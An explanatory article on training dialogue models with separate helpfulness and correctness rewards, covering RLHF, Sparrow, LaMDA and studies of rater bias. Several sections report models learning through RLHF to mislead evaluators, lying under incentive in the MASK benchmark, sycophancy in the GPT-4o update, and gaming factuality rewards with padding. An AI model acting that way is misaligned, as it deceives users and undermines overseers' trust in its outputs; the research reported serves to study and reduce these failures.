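# Helpfulness and Correctness as Separate Training Objectives for Dialogue Models

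## What do helpfulness and correctness mean in training a dialogue model?

A dialogue model is a language model trained to hold a conversation. People want its replies to be both helpful and true. These aims mostly coincide, since a wrong answer is rarely much use. But to train a model to be helpful, developers usually ask raters which reply they like best, and those ratings do not measure truth. Some developers have therefore given each aim its own ratings and its own reward. The fullest early account of this approach is *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), which describes Sparrow, a question-answering model from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

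### Training a model on people's ratings

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in large amounts of text, mostly from the web. Without further training, it simply continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which has had only this first kind of training. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it continued with George W. Bush's name, then moved on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which has also had the later training, named Bush and gave the dates of his two terms. Only Tülu's output is usable as an answer, although both contain the right name.

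The later training starts with imitation, where developers show the model questions paired with good answers until it reliably replies in that format. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge the model's replies, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because mathematically it is a rule for choosing the next words given the words so far.

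RLHF begins by sampling several replies to the same question. The policy chooses its words partly at random, so the replies can differ. Glaese and colleagues give "What is the radius of Earth?" as an example of a factual question. The policy might produce reply A, "About 6,371 kilometres on average", and reply B, "It is several thousand kilometres".

People then rate the replies. Sparrow's raters saw an unfinished dialogue with several candidate next turns and picked the best one, a judgement called a per-turn preference. The dialogue then continued from the chosen turn. Asking raters to choose makes sense because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one.

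Human raters cannot keep up with the number of replies that reinforcement learning gets through, so developers fit a reward model to stand in for them. This is usually a language model with a changed output: it returns a single number for a whole reply, where the original would return a next word. If the ratings are choices between replies, the result is a preference reward model. The standard way to fit one uses a formula from Bradley and Terry (1952), which turns two scores into the probability that a rater prefers one reply to the other:

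$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula predicts that about 82 raters in 100 would choose A. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the rater's actual choice, which is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. In the second case, training raises B's score and lowers A's. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that became the template for this method, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts.

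The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 82 per cent, so no particular score means "good", let alone "true". Lambert makes the same point about the data, noting that the reply a rater chooses is often better than the others but not correct, and that sometimes every reply is wrong.

With a reward model in hand, developers update the policy. They sample fresh replies, score them, and adjust the policy so that high-scoring replies become more likely. Left to itself this goes wrong, because the reward model is a stand-in and the policy can drift towards odd text that happens to score well. Developers therefore add a charge for moving away from the model that training started from, the KL penalty (after Kullback and Leibler, who devised the underlying measure of distance between probabilities). The policy $\pi$ that training looks for is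 the one that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the conversation so far, $y$ a reply that the policy produces, $r$ the reward, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the starting model and $\beta$ a number that the developers set. The KL term is an average, over the policy's own replies, of the logarithm of how much likelier each reply has become. If reply A had a probability of 0.1 under the starting model and now has 0.4, its contribution is the logarithm of 4, about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1, that takes 0.14 off the reward for A, which hardly matters. With $\beta$ at 1 it takes off 1.39, nearly all of the 1.5 points by which A outscored B. A large $\beta$ thus keeps the policy close to where it began, and a small one leaves it free to chase reward. Glaese and colleagues used the penalty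 to stop Sparrow from collapsing onto a single high-scoring reply.

The cycle then repeats. Raters judged replies from Sparrow's improved policy, their judgements were added to the reward models' training data, and the updated reward models were used to train the next policy.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method for updating the policy. The policy generates a group of replies to one prompt, and training compares each reply's reward with the group's average. The update makes replies with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

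*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as now a standard part of training and lists three possible sources for the reward: a preference reward model, a second language model that grades replies against written criteria, or a program that checks the answer. The update works the same way with all three because it uses only a number for each reply. A program can supply that number for a sum or a piece of code, but no such program exists for most of what people ask a dialogue model, so developers have to decide what the number should measure.

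### What counts as helpful

A helpful reply answers the user's question, stays on topic, and comes in a form the user can use. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, add that a helpful assistant is concise, asks for missing details when it needs them, and steers users away from ill-conceived plans. Their example is someone who wants to build a website in assembly language, for whom the best help may be to suggest a different approach.

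Raters usually report which answer they prefer, rather than judging helpfulness or correctness directly. DeepMind's *Building safer dialogue agents* (2022), a plain-language account of Sparrow, describes showing people several answers to the same question and asking which they liked most. DeepMind then used these choices to train a model of how useful an answer is. Liking is a reasonable proxy for usefulness and is easy to collect, but it also reflects everything else that makes a reply attractive, including whether it sounds right.

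### Four things that pass for correctness

The word "correct" is harder to pin down, because people use it for at least four different properties of a reply.

Correctness can mean truth, that the reply describes the world as it is. Developers want this, but they cannot simply ask raters to judge it. DeepMind acknowledges that checking Sparrow's answers is difficult even for experts. When Glaese and colleagues wanted to estimate the truth of those answers, some of them fact-checked 200 conversations by hand.

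Another is support. Sparrow can run a Google search and show a short passage from a web page next to its reply, and raters said whether the passage convinced them that the reply was correct. A reply can have full support from a page that is wrong, and Glaese and colleagues did not examine how trustworthy the sources were. They suspected that Sparrow kept breaking its rules on medical advice and stereotypes partly because it could find web pages, including forums, that seemed to support such replies.

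Plausibility is a much weaker test. Sparrow's raters marked a reply as plausible if it was "reasonable, on topic, could be true". Raters can judge this without looking anything up, which makes the question attractive but also means a confident error can pass. The definition also includes "on topic", so a measure intended for correctness partly measures helpfulness.

Glaese and colleagues adopted a working definition of correctness that is close to support. Roughly, a statement is correct if common sense or evidence from a trustworthy source backs each of its factual claims. They accepted that this definition excludes some true statements and does not cover conclusions drawn by combining many sources. Its advantage is that raters can apply it. Later systems use a program to check each claim against retrieved evidence, so they also measure support.

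The fourth property, honesty, is whether a model's statements match its beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's belief as the answer it gives consistently when nothing pushes it to answer otherwise. Accuracy is whether that belief matches the facts. Suppose a model, asked neutrally, correctly puts the US poverty rate in 2020 at 11.4 per cent, but then writes in a press statement that the rate was under 5 per cent. The model is accurate but dishonest. A model can also be honest but inaccurate, if it states a mistaken figure that it believes.

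Ren and colleagues built 1,500 test cases of this sort. In each, they gave the model a task that created an incentive to state something false, then asked it about the same fact three times in neutral terms and compared the answers. They tested 30 widely used models of the time. The more capable ones tended to have accurate beliefs in over 70 per cent of cases, but no model in their main comparison was clearly honest in more than 46 per cent (the remainder includes evasions and refusals as well as lies). Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training computation (rank correlation 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The prompts were designed to draw out lies, so these rates don't indicate how often models lie in everyday use, and the models came from several companies whose later training also differed. Still, the opposite correlations are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model that knows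 more will also be more honest.

### One question, four replies

Earth's radius is enough to show these measures coming apart. Two more replies join A and B. Reply C is fluent and false: it gives Earth's diameter as its radius. Reply D is true but concerns another planet. Suppose that the rater also sees a passage that reads "Earth has a mean radius of 6,371 km and a mean diameter of 12,742 km". The definitions then give these verdicts:

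| Reply | Answers the question? | True? | Supported by the passage? | Plausible, as Sparrow's raters understood it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. "About 6,371 kilometres on average." | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B. "It is several thousand kilometres." | Barely | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. "Earth is not a perfect sphere, but its mean radius is 12,742 kilometres." | Only in form | No | No | Yes, unless the rater knows the figure |
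| D. "Jupiter, the largest planet, has a mean radius of about 69,911 kilometres." | No | Yes | No | No, because it is off topic |

Reply B is entirely correct but nearly useless. A reward based on the share of claims that evidence supports would give A and B the same perfect score. Training that rewarded only correctness would therefore not steer the policy toward A over B.

Reply C is the opposite case. It looks like a good answer, with a precise number and a knowledgeable aside. A rater choosing between B and C without seeing the passage may well pick C, and the Bradley-Terry fit would then raise the scores of similar replies. Even with the passage, a hurried rater might spot "12,742 km" in it and mark the reply as supported. A careful rater would catch the mistake, so the measure of support depends on how carefully raters read.

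Reply D contains nothing false, but it fails both tests used as proxies for truth. It fails on support because the passage is about a different planet, and on plausibility because Sparrow's question to raters also covers relevance.

The table has no column for honesty because a rater who sees only the reply and the passage can't tell whether the reply is honest. Reply C might be a sincere mistake, but if the same model gives 6,371 kilometres whenever someone asks it neutrally, C looks more like a lie.

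### Where the terms came from

The vocabulary goes back to Askell and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who proposed in 2021 that an AI system is aligned with people's values if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They defined "honest" broadly, so that it covered both truth and honesty as those terms are used above. An honest model had to give accurate information and be calibrated, meaning that claims it makes with 80 per cent confidence should be right 80 per cent of the time. It also had to be candid about its own abilities, and not merely imitate the manner of a modest expert.

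Askell and colleagues considered whether honesty needed to be a separate aim. People value honesty, so an assistant that served their interests would be honest anyway, and honesty could in principle fall under helpfulness. They kept it separate because they judged it "important and distinct enough to warrant particular attention". They also thought it was the most objective of the three aims, so developers might train parts of it with less human input, for instance by testing the model's calibration on factual claims or by letting it search.

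Anthropic dropped "honest" from the title of its next paper on the subject, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). The researchers explain in a footnote that they did not focus explicitly on honesty because they believed techniques other than pure human feedback might train it better. Their models still improved on tests of honesty.

A few months later, Glaese and colleagues adopted the three-part scheme for Sparrow but replaced "honest" with "correct", explaining that their methods did not address honesty directly. They trained Sparrow for correctness using judgements about evidence and a few rules against false claims that raters might let pass, such as a claim to have a body. They thought that addressing honesty would also require other tools, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model when it produces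 an answer.

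## Why is one overall preference score not enough?

The argument for a separate correctness reward is that raters often choose fluent but wrong replies, such as reply C with its wrong radius for Earth, and that training on these choices makes confident errors more common. Researchers have tested both claims since 2023. The results mostly support them, but raters are less easily fooled than the argument implies, and some of the same experiments also provide evidence against using a separate correctness reward.

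### What raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, measured how much a factual error lowers a text's overall rating. They collected 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group of crowdworkers rated each text from 1 to 5 by whatever standard they liked. A second group marked which of ten faults each text had, such as factual errors, repetition or refusing a reasonable request. A regression estimated how much each fault lowered the overall rating. Refusals lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it by much less.

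Raters miss factual errors partly because finding one may mean looking something up, whereas anyone can see a refusal. A reply's tone also affects how many errors they report. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to sound either authoritative or unsure, without telling the raters, and carefully checked a sample of the replies themselves. Crowdworkers overlooked more factual errors when the reply sounded authoritative. They also reported more errors in unsure replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer in the unsure replies.

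Raters also tend to favor replies that agree with the user. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to seek approval by telling users what they want to hear. They took 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's public data on helpfulness, had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, and fitted a regression to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors. But no single feature changed a reply's probability of being chosen by more than about six percentage points, and truthfulness also made a reply more likely to be chosen.

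Sharma and colleagues then tested the preference reward model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions and asks for a comment, and compared the scores of three kinds of reply: a bare correction, a correction that explained the mistake, and a persuasive reply that agreed with the user. The persuasive reply outscored the bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The explained correction usually outscored the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45 per cent of the time. Both corrections were true, so most of the difference in their scores came from the explanation. Crowdworkers without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

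This was a hard test, because the researchers had picked each persuasive reply as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. In a more informative variation, they put a request for truthful answers at the start of the dialogue, and the same reward model selected less sycophantic replies. The model had evidently learned something about truth that its ordinary score did not fully reflect.

### What training does with the gap

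A reward model's blind spots matter mainly when training leads a model to exploit them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model based on Llama 2 7B read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers trained one version with a reward model fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models, and another with a reward model fitted to human judgements of such arguments. In the second task, a model wrote programs and was rewarded when they passed the two simplest tests for each problem. This imitated human checkers, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

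Human evaluators then judged answers from before and after training. They had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
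| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three cases, but they became better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the question-answering model often contradicted itself or invented evidence that was plainly irrelevant. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

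Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether the output was correct. Those models did become more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less when they were wrong. This is the best evidence for a separate correctness reward, since it suggests that the problem was the reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the models were small, and the evaluators had only three minutes, which is not enough to read 5,000 tokens. With an hour, they might have caught many of the errors.

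### Do current reward models still underrate errors?

These experiments used models that are now two or three years old, and developers have since built better reward models. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100 of them in *RewardBench 2*. The factuality part of their benchmark has 475 prompts, each with one accurate reply and three inaccurate ones, so guessing would score 25 per cent. The best system scored 87.2 per cent. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a conventional reward model that led the overall ranking, scored 84.6 per cent. One overall score can therefore catch most factual errors, at least of the kind in this benchmark.

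Two studies give reasons to discount the result somewhat. Land and Bikel (2026, *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*) looked for wrong labels in seven benchmarks, including this one, by finding questions on which stronger models did worse. On the preference benchmarks, the same Skywork model matched the wrong labels 78 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent for other reward models. It may have trained on overlapping data, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmarks. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of superficial cues in text data, found that markdown headers helped to distinguish good replies from bad in RewardBench 2's factuality section, so a reward model could gain some points there from layout alone.

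*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test on five reward models, including the Skywork leader. The test used right and wrong answers to the same questions, some of them prefixed with the hedge "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". All five models tended to score a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When only the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6 per cent on average. The argument predicts this preference for confident error, and even the best available reward models showed it.

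The same five models also favoured users' wrong answers. Fein and colleagues kept only the questions that a reward model got right without a user's suggestion, then added a wrong one. The models then favoured the user's answer between 24 and 63 per cent of the time, and the Skywork leader did so 31 per cent of the time. The researchers could reduce the penalty on hedging by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before giving a score. The same method did not work for agreement with mistaken users, because it also weakened agreement with users who were right.

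Fixing such biases one at a time can cause new problems. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained not to favour long answers, tended to penalise correct answers for being long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias tends to redirect training towards the others.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained simple classifiers to predict human ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness from a reward model's internal state. For one reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B, the classifiers sorted replies into three levels of helpfulness with 71.8 per cent accuracy, but into three levels of correctness with only 51.5 per cent. With two levels, the gap disappeared (71.1 per cent for helpfulness and 72.6 per cent for correctness). The reward model seems to represent whether a reply is broadly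 correct, but not whether it is partly or fully correct. Some of the gap may come from how the researchers grouped the ratings into levels.

The claim that raters like flattery is less well supported. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) re-examined three public sets of human choices, including the Anthropic data that Sharma and colleagues had used. They measured how much more often raters chose the more agreeable reply than the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which drew its raters from five countries. It was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

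Raters' preferences depended heavily on who they were and what the researchers asked of them. When a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters leaned slightly against it. Raters do not always reward flattery, then, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model can learn a general link between agreement and reward from cases where the user was right, then apply it where the user is wrong. This may be part of why reward models still favour replies that agree with mistaken users.

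The problem remains when a language model replaces human raters. In one example from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), correcting a reply's factual error raised an automated judge's score by only 0.1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using automated judges. The model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often when the judges' instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy than when they played those values down. This effect is modest, especially since the researchers chose values likely to produce it.

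### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case outside the laboratory was an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

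OpenAI says it trained on several reward signals rather than a single preference score. These covered, among other things, whether answers were correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also believes the thumbs data probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

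This can happen even if the primary signal stays the same. Suppose the primary signal scores a candid reply 1 point above a flattering one, while the thumbs data scores the flattering reply 1.5 points higher. If the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 and the thumbs data 0.2, the candid reply wins by 0.5, but if each has a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply wins by 0.25. These numbers are invented because OpenAI did not publish its weights.

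OpenAI's standard evaluations before launch looked good but missed the problem, because none of those it used to decide on launches tracked sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model, as one would expect if it flattered them. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly" off, and others worried about its tone, but the testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the positive results and launched the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds for blocking a launch, even when user trials look good.

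The episode supports only part of the case for separate objectives. It shows the danger of rewarding what users like, and of testing the model by asking whether users like it. But OpenAI already had separate signals, including one for correctness, and they did not prevent the failure.

### Correct plans that did not help

A reward for correctness alone would fail in the opposite way, as reply B did when it put Earth's radius at "several thousand kilometres". Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025) observed a less obvious version of this failure in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They gave 126 people 300 questions, either arithmetic problems or trivia questions that needed several facts. For each question, language models had written two step-by-step plans, which the researchers checked by hand. Participants said which plan they thought would help more, then received one of the two at random. They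 had three minutes to try to answer the question with that plan and a calculator or web search.

The researchers judged how helpful a plan was by how often and how fast people reached the right answer with it, adjusting for each person's skill. People preferred the more helpful plan 52 per cent of the time in arithmetic and 55.7 per cent in trivia, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The six reward models the researchers tested did little better, at 51 to 60 per cent. Participants did about equally well with the plan they had preferred and the one they had rejected, so personal taste does not explain the result.

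Balepur and colleagues examined 100 failed attempts by people and an AI agent to answer questions using the 25 least helpful plans. In most, the plan's step was correct, but the person or agent carried it out badly. One pair of plans concerned the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works. The first told users to find his "major films" and the second his "biggest box office hit". Users preferred the second, but several searched for its exact wording and landed on an irrelevant page. Everyone with the first plan answered correctly, compared with two thirds of those with the second.

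Checking the steps for accuracy would not have helped a developer separate the good plans from the bad. The result also undermines per-turn preferences, the usual measure of helpfulness, which were a poor proxy for help here. The study probably overstates how poor. Each plan had only about seven attempts on average, so the researchers' own ranking of the plans is uncertain, and they counted ties as coin flips, which pulls the agreement figures towards 50 per cent. They had also screened out the obviously bad plans, which people would have found easy to reject.

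### The case for keeping one score

Several of these results also support keeping a single score, because extra labels cost money. Correctness labels cost more than most because somebody has to check the answers. Wen and colleagues paid up to $3 for each judgement of an answer and up to $9 for each program. At $3 each, one correctness judgement for each of InstructGPT's roughly 33,000 prompts would cost about $100,000, which a large company can afford more easily than a university group. Measuring whether answers actually help people is also expensive. The planning study cost $4,000 for its 300 questions.

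A stronger argument for using a single score is that raters can judge both aims at once when they have the evidence in front of them. A rater who sees that reply C contradicts the passage beside it will already mark it down for the error. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) partly tests this with about 12,000 votes on replies from models that search the web and cite their sources. For about 800 conversations, a language model checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. Supporting citations were associated with a higher chance of winning, but irrelevant citations were associated with nearly the same increase (coefficients of 0.285 and 0.273).

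The voters could have checked the evidence, but there is little sign that they did. This is only a correlation, and nobody had told them to check. People do react to faults they can see without opening a source. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges marked down research answers whose citations did not match the reference list. A short passage next to the reply, as Sparrow's raters had, is also easier to check than a list of links. Still, the Search Arena votes are a reason to ask raters explicitly whether the evidence supports a reply, rather than assume that their preferences reflect this.

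Asking raters about correctness explicitly also has limits. Hosking and colleagues mixed in some replies that belonged to a different prompt. These were no more likely than others to contain factual errors, and the crowdworkers had been told to judge facts regardless of the request, but they still reported more factual errors in them. They had apparently decided that the reply was bad and then found fault with everything about it. In HelpSteer, the set of rated replies from which Huo and colleagues took their correctness labels, the ratings for helpfulness and correctness nearly coincide. When the same hurried rater answers both questions, the second answer may therefore mostly repeat the first. Separating the two is worthwhile when the correctness label comes from a better check than the preference did, such as one with more time, a passage to read or a known answer.

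Finally, developers who use separate scores still have to decide how much each one counts. A rater choosing between two replies can weigh a slightly wrong date against a much clearer explanation, and can treat a wrong dose of medicine far more seriously. With two rewards, developers have to set the weights in advance, usually for all prompts at once, and the GPT-4o update shows how easily they can get them wrong. A separate factuality reward also gives a model new ways to raise its score without giving better replies. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward based on the number of supported claims and the total number of claims in a reply, plus a relevance term that contributes little. A model could raise that reward by padding a biography with true statements that had nothing to do with the person.

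## How does Sparrow divide its rules between helpfulness and correctness?

Before developers can reward helpfulness and correctness separately, they have to decide which faults count against which aim. For Sparrow, Glaese and colleagues set this out in a list of 23 written rules, which fall into four groups:

| Group | Rules | What they ask of Sparrow |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4 | Make sense, stay on topic, be receptive, avoid repetition |
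| Misinformation and correctness | 7 | For example: give no medical, legal or financial advice, and promote no conspiracy theories |
| Specific harms | 11 | For example: make no threats or insults, use no stereotypes, and do not claim to have a body |
| General harm | 1 | Make no statement "that could be considered harmful" |

More than half the rules concern the third aim, avoiding harm. DeepMind says it drew the rules about harmful advice and posing as a person from existing research on language harms and from talks with experts. It calls the whole list preliminary and says a better one would need input from a wider range of experts, users and affected groups.

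### Why some faults get a rule

Glaese and colleagues based the four helpfulness rules on failures they saw in an earlier model. That model was Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model they had turned into a dialogue agent only by giving it a written prompt. The rules don't fully define helpfulness, since Reply B, the vague answer about Earth's radius, breaks none of them. The researchers used the per-turn preference to cover the rest.

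The correctness rules have a different origin. They prohibit kinds of false statement that raters might otherwise let pass. These rules too cover only part of the aim, since most factual errors break none of the seven. Reply C, for example, gives the wrong radius but breaks none of the rules in the table. Glaese and colleagues relied on judgements about evidence to catch such errors.

The rules in both groups fill gaps in a broader judgement. The real division in Sparrow is between these two judgements, one about preference and the other about evidence.

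### Where the boundary blurs

The main text of the Sparrow paper treats a model's claim to have a body as a matter of correctness, while the appendix lists the rule against such claims under harm. Both placements are reasonable, because the claim is false and may also lead people to trust or confide in the system as they would in a person.

The Sparrow paper's appendix puts the rules on medical, legal and financial advice under correctness, but they limit what Sparrow may offer and do not test whether it is true. If a user asks how doctors treat a sprained ankle and Sparrow accurately summarises a good page, the answer is true, supported and useful, but it still breaks the rule on medical advice. Glaese and colleagues include real dialogues in which Sparrow cited a source for its advice and raters still marked the rule as broken. The rule can also reduce the evidence Sparrow shows, because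 in some of the cases where raters wanted evidence and Sparrow gave none, it had rightly declined a medical question. A low violation rate on the correctness rules therefore reflects caution as well as accuracy.

Both odd placements make sense if the rules are grouped by type of harm. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey that informed the rules, lists poor medical or legal information under "misinformation harms". It has a separate category for harms that arise from how people interact with a machine, which would include a machine passing for a person.

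The helpfulness rules also involve correctness. A model that is receptive to every objection will give in to users who are wrong, which is the sycophancy described earlier. Avoiding this requires a separate signal about whether the user or the model is right.

### How LaMDA drew the line

*LaMDA* (Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues, 2022) describes a Google dialogue model that had separate labels eight months before Sparrow, but divided them differently, into quality, safety and groundedness.

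Quality is the average of three judgements: whether a reply makes sense in context, whether it is specific to that context, and whether it is interesting. Making sense is not enough by itself, because a simple program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70 per cent for making sense, higher than some large dialogue models.

Groundedness, which is close to what this account calls support, is measured only on replies that make claims about the outside world. It is the percentage of those replies whose claims an authoritative source can back. Informativeness is the percentage of all replies that make such claims and have a source to back them. If 40 replies in 100 make factual claims and sources support 30 of them, groundedness is 75 per cent and informativeness is 30 per cent. If the model then makes claims in only 10 replies, all of them supported,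 groundedness rises to 100 per cent and informativeness falls to 10 per cent. Reporting both figures lets readers see when a model has become more accurate by making fewer factual claims.

Thoppilan and colleagues trained LaMDA to predict the quality and safety ratings of its own candidate replies. LaMDA discarded any candidate whose predicted safety fell below a threshold, then ranked the rest by quality, with sense counting three times as much as specificity or interest. For groundedness, crowdworkers looked up the claims in LaMDA's replies and rewrote the replies to fit what they found, and LaMDA learned to do the same. In one example, it drafted a claim that the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne had inspired Miró, searched and found no support for it, and replaced it with a sourced remark about Gascoigne's background in Japanese flower arrangement.

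LaMDA filtered replies for safety first, so an interesting reply could not make up for being unsafe. Sparrow's training adds its rewards together, so in principle a strong score on one can offset a weak score on another. LaMDA's aims still overlapped, because training on the quality and safety labels also raised groundedness, even before any training on search. With search added, known sources could back 73.2 per cent of the replies that made factual claims.

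LaMDA's developers also measured helpfulness, but only for specific roles, and they included correctness in the definition. A reply counted as helpful if the user had looked up its information, found it correct, and found the reply useful. When LaMDA played Mount Everest for teaching purposes, 65 per cent of its replies met this standard, compared with 18 per cent for the model before fine-tuning. Replies failed mainly because about 30 per cent of them contained facts that could not be traced to a known source. The definition is sensible for judging a finished product, since a persuasive error never counts as help. It is less useful for diagnosis, because a low score could mean that the replies were wrong or that they were not useful.

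The two developers also sorted similar statements differently. LaMDA's safety objectives cover medical advice, financial advice and harmful misinformation, most of which Sparrow's list puts under correctness. Sparrow may not claim to have a body, but LaMDA's graders excused claims made in character. They required no source for "I baked three cakes last week" and let the Everest persona talk about climbers reaching "the top of me". The facts are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from what each developer wanted the product to do.

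Thoppilan and colleagues had crowdworkers judge replies against individual safety objectives, but merged the results into a single score. They call this a key limitation because it left little room to separate the objectives or weight them differently. Sparrow's developers kept each rule separate, both when they collected data and when they trained a classifier on it.

### One classifier for 23 rules

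A classifier that recognises broken rules needs examples of them, and ordinary conversations contain few threats or slurs. Glaese and colleagues therefore used adversarial probing. They assigned each rater one rule, asked them to try to get Sparrow to break it in conversation, and then had them judge whether it had. To measure violation rates, they probed 18 of the 23 rules, dropped the "unsure" ratings and grouped the rest into "broken" and "followed".

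Probing is hard on raters, who spend their time provoking abuse. Out of concern for their well-being, the researchers collected less data on some rules, including those on stereotypes and insults. Many of the raters who chose preferred replies had never done the probing or rule-rating tasks, so they may have picked rule-breaking replies without knowing it. This is one way separate ratings can train a model toward conflicting behavior.

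The probing produced 14,576 dialogues for training the rule reward model. That averages about 630 for each of the 23 rules, which is not much for training a separate classifier per rule. Glaese and colleagues instead trained one classifier, a version of Chinchilla, for all the rules. Its prompt contains the dialogue, the text of one rule, and a yes-or-no question about whether the dialogue breaks that rule. The probabilities it assigns to the two answers are used to estimate whether the rule was broken. To check the same dialogue against another rule, the developers change the rule's text and run the classifier again.

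This works because a language model can already interpret a rule's wording before any of this training, including roughly what counts as an insult. Training on dialogues about insults may also help it detect threats. The design also saves memory because the rule reward model, the preference reward models and the policy share the lower 64 of Chinchilla's 80 layers and differ only in the top 16.

Developers still build rewards this way, usually with a language model as the judge. *RewardAnything* (2025) aims to train a reward model that can score replies against any principle written in plain language, including ones not seen in training. *AutoRule* (2025) has a judge score each rule 0 or 1, and argues that this leaves less room for error, and for policies to exploit, than a finely graded score. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) allows a third answer,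 "part", and tells the judge to ignore fluency and style unless the criterion mentions them. That instruction is meant to address a problem Hosking and colleagues found in people, whose dislike of a reply affected how they judged its facts. Written criteria also make a reward easier to audit, as *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out, because a developer can see which criterion a reply failed.

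### Specific rules against one general rule

Glaese and colleagues tested whether such detailed rules were worthwhile. They collected 1,078 dialogues with the prompted Chinchilla baseline, some with a less safe prompt that made violations easier to provoke. In 538 dialogues, participants tried to make the model break one specific harm rule. In the other 540, they tried to make it break the general harm rule, and their instructions listed the specific rules as examples. New raters then judged every dialogue against every rule. Two people rated each pairing of dialogue and rule, and each person judged at most five rules per dialogue to avoid fatigue.

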